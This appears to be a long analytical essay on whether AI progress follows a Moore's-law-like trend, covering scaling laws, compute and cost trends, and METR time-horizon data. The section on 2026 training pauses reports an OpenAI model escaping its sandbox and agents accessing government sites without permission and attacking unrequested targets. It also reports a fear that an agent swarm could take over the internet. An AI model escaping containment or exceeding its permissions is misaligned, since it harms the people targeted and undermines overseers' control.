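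A different kind of doubt arose in late 2024, when *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that unnamed employees at Google and Anthropic were disappointed by their larger models. It named the supply of training data as one limit. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found underwhelming. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. Toby Ord concluded in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pre-training had stalled.

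A company may stop increasing compute even if more compute would still help. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two practical explanations for the pause: chips were scarce, and reinforcement learning offered similar gains for far less money. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a GPT-5 trained with as much compute as the old trend implied would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. He did not expect a pre-training run of that size, about 10²⁷ operations, before 2027.

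Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, is weaker evidence for scaling than it first appeared. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pre-training and later training, and saw no limits ahead. Tunguz, in *Gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact*, took this as confirmation that the scaling laws still hold. But he also said the model had the same number of parameters as its predecessor, so the gain may have come from better methods or data. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pre-training was still yielding gains. Outsiders cannot check this against the loss curves of the largest models, because the companies do not publish them.

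Smaller experiments continue to support the method. The 2026 study *Predict before you train* applied it to particle physics, using a billion simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The researchers fitted a curve to small models, then trained five more models to test it. The measured losses were all within 0.7% of the curve's predictions. *Small-Scale Experiments* found scaling laws even in models with only a few million parameters, provided the researchers tuned each one carefully.

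How far such curves extend is less certain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a "local empirical model", because the slope can differ between experimental settings. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent but notes that the power-law form may partly result from how researchers fit the curves. A prediction one or two steps beyond the data is therefore much more trustworthy than one that spans another factor of a million.

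### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" is broader than any of these formulas. He told Patel that he wrote it in 2017 with robotics and game-playing systems in mind as well as language models. As he recalled, the document listed seven factors: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling (such as predicting text or reaching a goal), and two kinds of technique, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the numbers inside the model stable.

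The 2020 experiments support his view that clever new methods matter little compared with these factors, because the network's shape made little difference. Chinchilla, which improved on Gopher mainly through a better balance between model size and data, also supports it.

The hypothesis is hard to refute, however, because "quality" of data and "an objective that can keep scaling" are broad enough to include many clever techniques. If researchers find a better way to reward a model, Amodei can count it as a better objective. The hypothesis would clearly fail if an important skill stopped improving however much of all seven factors a company supplied. Amodei told Patel that supposed barriers had so far ended up "dissolving within the big blob of compute".

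### Does reinforcement learning scale the same way?

The hypothesis implies that reinforcement learning should also improve predictably with scale. Amodei told Patel that the pattern was "just the same" as in pre-training. As evidence, he said that other companies had published log-linear gains on mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw such gains on a wide variety of tasks.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, plots accuracy on AIME, a hard contest for American high-school students, against the logarithm of compute. The points lie close to a straight line, both for more training and for more time spent on each answer. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74%. *T1* (2025), a study of an openly published model, also plots accuracy on the 2024 contest at successive stages of training and with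 longer answers.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from the slope of OpenAI's line that a hundred times more training compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. Using a hundred times more compute while answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Achieving the second improvement through training alone would take roughly 10,000 times the training compute. The training chart for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, had about the same slope.

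Companies could afford such steep increases because they started from a small base. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used less than 4% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in one of its early reasoning models. If reinforcement learning is 1% of training compute, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the cost of training. Once it equals pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded that companies could make only one or two more large increases cheaply.

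Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* similarly predicts that growth in reinforcement learning compute will slow to the rate for training compute overall, about fourfold a year. At Ord's slope of roughly 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, that would add about nine points a year to a contest score.

The slope is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read it from a few points on a chart whose horizontal axis had no numbers. It also argues that better methods have probably made the slope steeper since then. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the cost.

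A more detailed study had appeared four months before Patel said there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model practised on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 that they had held back. They fitted an S-curve with a ceiling:

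R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R is the share of problems solved, R₀ the share at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and B the steepness. With B set at 1 for illustration, the model makes 9% of its gain by a tenth of C_mid, 50% by C_mid, 91% by ten times C_mid and 99% by a hundred times. The middle of that curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, so OpenAI's log-linear chart is consistent with it. Ord also supposed that the straight line was the central part of an S-curve.

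Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to forecast the next 50,000. The results followed the forecast closely. Their best combination of methods had a ceiling of 61%, but that ceiling was specific to the model, dataset and method. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute turned out worse with a lot of it.

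Amodei is therefore right that reinforcement learning can be predictable, although the public runs are much smaller than those at the leading companies. But "just the same" overstates its similarity to pre-training. Pre-training loss approaches a floor gradually over many orders of magnitude of compute, whereas in this study a single method achieved most of its possible gain within a much narrower range. Further progress then requires a new method, a larger model or new tasks. A series of such changes could still produce a steady trend, as successive S-curves did for computer chips, but that would take continued innovation as well as compute.

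### From lower loss to useful skill

Scaling laws for pre-training predict how well a model guesses the next token, which is of little use to customers by itself. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss (better next-token prediction) would also improve performance on useful tasks. They also warned that smooth progress in the loss could hide what look like sudden changes in ability.

In practice, lower loss has usually come with better performance on tasks. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and was better at almost everything researchers tested. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites 2024 work by Gadre and others that links pre-training loss to performance on other tasks. But the link is loose, so an expensive model can still disappoint. Transformer reported that You believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

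The looseness can also work in Amodei's favour. Forethought points out that the financial value of a model may grow much faster than its technical scores, so spending that reduces loss only slightly can still earn an excellent return. It suggests that people like Amodei were so impressed by the scaling laws because they saw that companies could increase spending by a factor of thousands before running out of money, and that the reward might justify the cost.

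The loss scale also has no point that marks human-level work. A company could predict the loss of its next model to three decimal places and still not know whether the model could do an accountant's job. Amodei has to combine the scaling laws with tests of finished models to estimate when AI will reach that level.

### Is a learning method missing?

One of Patel's objections came from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit more compute eventually beat human ingenuity, which Amodei considers basically the same idea as his own hypothesis. But Sutton doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. In Patel's paraphrase, something with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, or specially built practice environments to learn how to use Excel or a web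 browser. Patel said he was unsure whether Sutton would put it that way.

Models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters, and Amodei accepted that this was "a genuine puzzle". He argued that the comparison with a human lifetime is unfair because a model starts with random numbers, while a baby inherits a brain shaped by evolution. He placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and individual learning, and a trained model's learning from the text in front of it between long-term and short-term human learning.

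Patel asked why companies build practice environments for individual office programs if models can learn so well from the material in front of them. Amodei replied that the purpose is to cover a broad range of tasks. He recalled that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow range of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2, trained on a wide sample of the internet, began to generalise. When he gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, though it had never seen the task in that form. He expects similar generalisation as reinforcement learning expands from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

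The analogy is reasonable, but so far it is only an analogy, and it doesn't answer Sutton's point about efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same loss, which narrows the gap with people without closing it. But inefficiency matters to the forecast only if it makes some necessary skill too expensive to train. Companies can buy far more text and computing than a person could use in a lifetime, so a method can be inefficient and still reach human level. Forethought adds that if someone discovers a more efficient method, the data centres built for the present one could produce a sudden jump in capability.

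A model's slow learning is harder to make up for on the job, because an employer's tastes and habits are not in any large dataset and a company cannot buy more examples of them.

### Tasks that nobody can check

Amodei's remaining doubt about the technology itself is about tasks whose results a computer cannot check. Models can learn such tasks from less objective rewards, such as people's ratings of their answers, but those rewards are slower to collect and easier to get wrong.

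Patel thought this doubt revealed a deeper problem. He argued that people become good at things with or without clear feedback, so if models really generalised, the distinction should hardly matter. Amodei answered that he is almost sure because models already show "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He can imagine a partial failure, in which models master everything verifiable and carry much of that skill over to other work, but some of the rest stays out of reach.

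He gave no measurements of this generalisation, and the published training curves don't show whether it happens, because they come from mathematics and programming. Khatri and colleagues found that gains on their practice problems carried over to AIME, but AIME is also a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's announcement of o1 includes a small test that also covered other kinds of task. Human judges who compared answers without knowing which model had written them strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks. This result is for one early model, and later ones trained on a much wider range of tasks.

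A single job can include tasks on both sides of the boundary between work that can be graded automatically and work that can't. Patel noted that even a software engineer may have to write long memos about the vision for a project, which no automatic test can grade. Amodei replied that such memos are the company's job, not the engineer's, though he agreed that engineers write design documents. If Amodei is right about where the boundary lies, programming could be fully automated while deciding what to program still depends on skills that nobody knows how to score.

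## Records of computing power, efficiency and cost

Records of computing power look more like Moore's chart than any other evidence on AI progress does. The unit is a single arithmetic operation, which means the same now as in 2010, and the data cover the whole decade that Amodei refers to. The main public source is Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models.

### Training compute since 2010

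Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. At that rate, compute grows nearly three-million-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. A small vision model that the University of Montreal published in May 2010 took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate, over a trillion times as many. The trend predicts an increase of only about six-billion-fold over that period. The difference between these two models is larger because Grok 4's training run was exceptionally large and the Montreal model's was not.

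The trend has also held since researchers first measured it. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated growth at about fourfold a year. In 2024 it found four- to fivefold annual growth whether it measured all notable models, frontier models, the top language models or the top models within leading companies. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The newest data points are the least certain because companies now disclose little about their largest training runs. A line fitted over six years can also hide a pause as long as the one in pre-training after GPT-4.5.

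A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth since 2018 to more chips, or 48% if it counts only the five largest models at any time. Longer runs and faster chips account for the rest. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left this out.

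Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year and that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance than the year before. Together, these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth recorded. At that rate of chip improvement, a developer with a constant budget could have increased its training compute only about tenfold since early 2020, not 10,000-fold. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated slower growth in cost, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), and found that chips and staff were the largest expenses.

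Of these measures, the closest equivalent to Moore's law is chip performance per dollar, which doubles every 1.7 years. The growth has come in jumps. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Training compute has grown much faster, largely because companies chose to spend more.

### Getting more from the same compute

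Researchers also find ways to reach the same result with less compute, such as training a smaller model on more data, as was done for Chinchilla. They call this algorithmic efficiency. *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that this efficiency doubles every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed result shrinks by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

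The interval is wide because nobody can observe efficiency directly. Models from different years differ in size, data and method, so researchers have to separate the effects statistically. The efficiency gain may also depend on scale, as the benefit of the Chinchilla correction did.

Multiplying growth in compute by growth in efficiency gives the growth of "effective compute", the amount that a developer using the old methods would have needed to get the same result:

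5 × 2.8 = 14-fold a year.

Using the low and high ends of the efficiency interval, effective compute grows 9-fold or 26-fold a year. The central estimate is that it doubles about every three months, with a range of roughly two and a half to four months. The calculation assumes that efficiency gains apply fully to the largest models and that gains in pre-training are a fair guide to training as a whole, though neither is certain.

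### The price of a fixed result

Customers see gains in efficiency as lower prices for running a model. In *The plunging price of thought*, a September report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

His main example is GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well just under 18 months later for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the decline as roughly 725-fold. The example is far from typical,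 since at the average rate of 13-fold a year the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold over the same period.

Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI performance has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of compute and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. "Six times as fast" means that the price of a given score halves six times while the price of compute halves once, so cheaper chips can explain only about a sixth of the decline. The rest must come from other sources, such as better methods, smaller models and competition between sellers.

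Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. It also cites work that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics benchmark and only a 3.2-fold fall on another, and an earlier Epoch AI range of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Prices fall fast in all these estimates, but the rate depends heavily on the test and score the researcher picks.

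AI bills may not fall even when the price of a fixed score does. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the analysis does not measure average prices. Many customers move to the newest model when it comes out, and *The Price of Progress* finds that progress at the frontier has required more expensive models, so the price of the best available result may rise even as the price of matching last year's best falls sharply.

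| Series | Change per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, all notable models, since 2010 | ×4.4 | 5.6 months |
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | ×5 | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training frontier models | ×3.5 | 6.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | ×1.49 | 21 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | ×2.8 | 8 months |
| Effective compute | ×14 | 3.1 months |
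| Cost of a fixed benchmark score, since 2023 | ÷13 | 3.2 months |

Several of these series double within the four to twelve months that Amodei has given for intelligence. They are excellent evidence for a sort of Moore's law for computing power, but they measure inputs and prices, not intelligence. The record of training compute would look the same if companies had increased compute fivefold every year and their models had barely improved. Since the first reasoning models, Epoch AI's own index of capability has risen linearly, not exponentially.

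The price series comes closer to measuring ability because it includes a test score, but it holds that score constant. It therefore measures how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper and doesn't show when models will gain a new one. If a model first reached human level at some expert job at a price of $130 an hour, and the price then fell at Roodman's average rate, the same work would cost $10 an hour a year later. Amodei's "country of geniuses" requires millions of copies of a very capable model, and falling prices make those copies affordable.

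### Whether the inputs can keep growing

The supply of chips already casts some doubt on Amodei's second premise, that the growth will continue. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year for long if supply grows at that rate, though developers can make up the difference for a while by giving a single run a larger share of the world's chips or by training for longer.

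Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as the longest practical training run. It estimates that the computing power used at any one time in frontier runs grows about 2.4-fold a year, close to the growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. If runs stopped getting longer and total training compute grew only at that rate, its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to nine and a half. Growth would still be exponential and much faster than Moore's law, but forecasts based on the old rate would give dates that are too early.

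Planned data centres could roughly sustain fivefold annual growth in the computation used to train a model until early 2028, provided that a company is willing to give an entire site to a single model and serve its customers from somewhere else. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a standard, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 40% of its maximum speed, it would complete about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as Grok 4 needed. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. By then, fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would require a training run of about 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations, which Hyperion could finish in a little over seven months.

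The world can generate the electricity that data centres are projected to need, but delivering a gigawatt to one site is harder. *Compute & Hardware* cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity and as much as 108 one-gigawatt sites would use running at full power all year. The largest AI sites are approaching a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes use. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a one-gigawatt site in about two years, and notes that developers can also spread a training run across several data centres.

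An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it) and advanced packaging to join the two. *Compute & Hardware* identifies packaging and memory as the tightest constraints on production. Shortages were visible in 2026. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to preserve capacity for existing ones.

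The supply of AI chips is growing, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. Counting only the operations chips can perform understates some of the improvement. An index that accounts for memory and communication between chips suggests that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The added capacity helps companies serve customers and may also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model has to attempt a great many tasks.

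Text for pre-training is harder to buy. Under the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, data has to grow with the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute each year requires 2.2 times as much text. The amount people write does not grow that fast. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations used entirely for pre-training would need about 40 trillion tokens. Three more years of growth would raise that to over 450 trillion. Developers can reuse text, train on text that other models have written, or use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own attempts. A shortage of text would therefore be more likely to change how companies use compute than to stop its growth, and the scaling laws for pre-training would then predict the results less well.

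### Paying for it

Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The three companies' planned investment, up to $520 billion in total, would cover about 14 such data centres.

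Growth in AI developers' spending on computing has to slow well before late 2031. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill, including infrastructure, came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic kept up that pace from an annual rate of $40 billion, it would be spending $640 billion a year by late 2028, more than Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend in 2026. By late 2031 it would be spending about $41 trillion a year, more than the entire output of the United States.

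Amodei's hunch in February 2026 was that a "country of geniuses" would arrive in one to three years, so by early 2029 at the latest. Funding would become scarce at about the same time. If he is right about the date, the limit on funding hardly matters, but if the arrival is delayed by two or three years, his forecast would depend on growth continuing at the present rate, which nobody could then finance.

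Amodei has little doubt that a "country of geniuses" will arrive, but uncertainty about the date already limits his spending. He told Patel that data centres take one to two years to build and reserve, so a company has to commit money long before it knows what its revenue will be. If Anthropic bought a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year and its revenue reached only $800 billion, "no force on Earth" could save it from bankruptcy. A company that had bet everything on the country of geniuses arriving in mid-2027 would also go bankrupt if it arrived in mid-2028. He added that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute from mid-2027.

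If spending stayed flat, better chips and methods would still increase effective compute about fourfold a year (1.49 × 2.8), doubling it every six months instead of every three. This estimate may be optimistic, since researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which also need compute.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* concludes that growth in training compute, cost and power appears "set to continue through 2030". Some growth is plausible given the data centres already planned, but a fivefold increase every year is less so. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the scaling of compute "the key to AI progress", which implies that slower growth in compute should mean slower progress unless better methods make up the difference.

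### A limit that people choose

Premise 2 can also fail if companies slow down, as they began to in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had found AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had "additional safeguards", and it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*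 (November 2026) dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October.

Amodei called for a wider slowdown the same month, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He still believed in the trend he had described in Delhi but drew a new conclusion from it, telling CBS News that exponential growth was a "warning sign".

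He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He did not want to halt training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn much from present models, and he argued that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

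On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the decision. More than 100 technical staff would move from teams that advance capabilities to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. In the essay announcing these changes, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

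*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "A six-week delay is very substantial." That may be true for a company in a close race, but the delay is barely visible on the chart of training compute, because compute that grows fivefold a year grows by a factor of only 1.2 in six weeks. Chips also keep arriving while a company waits, so it can make its next run larger than the one it postponed, and compute may then return to its old path.

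A single company's delay may not affect the frontier, because the records follow the largest or cheapest models from any developer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that many people in the industry thought progress might soon need to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the American government to back an international framework that could restrain development.

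A lasting speed limit would change the forecast far more than a pause. In the formula from Amodei's argument, time = T × log₂(H/C), a six-week pause adds six weeks to the wait, however distant human level is. A speed limit lengthens the doubling time T, which lengthens the whole wait in proportion. If human level is five doublings away, AI reaches it in two and a half years when each doubling takes six months, but in three years and nine months when each takes nine months. The 14-day rule is a very mild speed limit. If a company produced a frontier model every three months and each one helped to build the next, the rule would lengthen the cycle by about 15% at most.

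Unlike a law of physics, Moore's law held partly because chip makers planned around it. The growth of AI compute depends on the decisions of even fewer companies, and the heads of two of the most important ones now want to go more slowly. Past data are a poor guide to what will happen if they do. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors allows for good and bad years, but it is based on technologies whose makers were trying to improve them, and it does not estimate the probability that makers will choose to hold back.

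Amodei's forecast is itself a reason to slow AI development, since the people who most firmly believe that progress will lead to dangerous machines have the strongest motive to slow it. When he gave Patel his odds in February, he allowed for turmoil inside AI companies and an invasion of Taiwan, but he did not list an agreed slowdown, which he was proposing seven months later. If AI now passes human level later than he predicted, he will be able to say that the technology could have done it on time, and this claim will be very hard to test.

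## How long a task AI can finish: the METR measurements

The best-known evidence that AI's abilities grow exponentially comes from METR, a research organisation. Amodei cited its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in his January essay. METR's chart plots the length of task each leading model can complete against the model's release date. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a straight line. The New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, as Nguyen and Fithian mention in their reanalysis of METR's data.

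### From tasks to a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them. One of the easiest, which takes a person three seconds, is to choose which of four files is a shell script (a small program made of typed commands). A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. A computer can score all the tasks.

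METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them doing the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

Next, each model attempts each task about eight times. It works as an agent, which means that it can run commands, look at the results and try again. METR records the successes and failures and fits a logistic curve to them:

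probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. METR then plots the logarithm of each model's h against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks roughly a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, which implies that β is about 0.86. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of completing a 2.4-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 60-hour task.

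The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Near its horizon, a model may reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also does not count easily divided work as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand short tasks.

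### The results from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that the first version of METR's paper, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months. A later revision gives 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this doubling time than in any single model's horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's measured horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would be about the same.

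In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because METR's estimates for the same models changed. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR concluded that the trend was "somewhat sensitive" to the choice of tasks.

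METR published its estimate of how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 can finish on 20 February, the day after Amodei spoke in Delhi, and corrected an error in its curve fitting on 3 March. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported the corrected figure of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the number literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so few tasks were left that were hard enough to measure the limit of its ability.

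METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR needed much longer ones. By May, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

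Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026 and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update added more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and that models were weaker on tasks that required judgment.

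| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original paper, revised | 207 days | ×3.4 |
| Since 2019 | Time Horizon 1.1, with older estimates for early models | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | ×4.6 |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | ×6.9 |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | ×17 |
| November 2026 update | Extended | about 110 days | ×10 |

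These measurements are the strongest support so far for Amodei's first premise, that AI capability has grown exponentially. Task length rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a little over 14 doublings in seven years. That is about one doubling every six months, well within the range of four to twelve months that Amodei has given for intelligence. But the record covers seven years, not the ten he mentioned, and growth has not been steady. A trend line that starts in 2024 has less than half the doubling time of one that starts in 2019.

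### Extending the line from February 2026

Opus 4.6 came out two weeks before the speech, so its 12 hours are a good starting point for the forecast that METR's data supported at the time. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. A working year is about 2,000. In the formula from Amodei's argument, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/12) = 3.8 for a month and log₂(2,000/12) = 7.4 for a year.

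Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait. The last row uses the rate from November, which nobody had in February.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 24 months, February 2028 | 48 months, February 2030 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 16 months, June 2027 | 32 months, October 2028 |
| 3.6 months (November update) | 14 months, April 2027 | 27 months, May 2028 |

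Amodei defines powerful AI as able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. If completing software tasks that take a person a working month is enough to meet that condition, the trend reaches it in one to two years, which agrees with his hunch of one to three. When Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend line, they expected AI to complete month-long tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. With another year of data, even the slower forecast falls before mid-2028.

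If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the twelvefold uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon shifts the date when AI reaches a horizon of one working month by only 15 months. That date would fall between August 2026, if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, and November 2027, if it was 5.3 hours.

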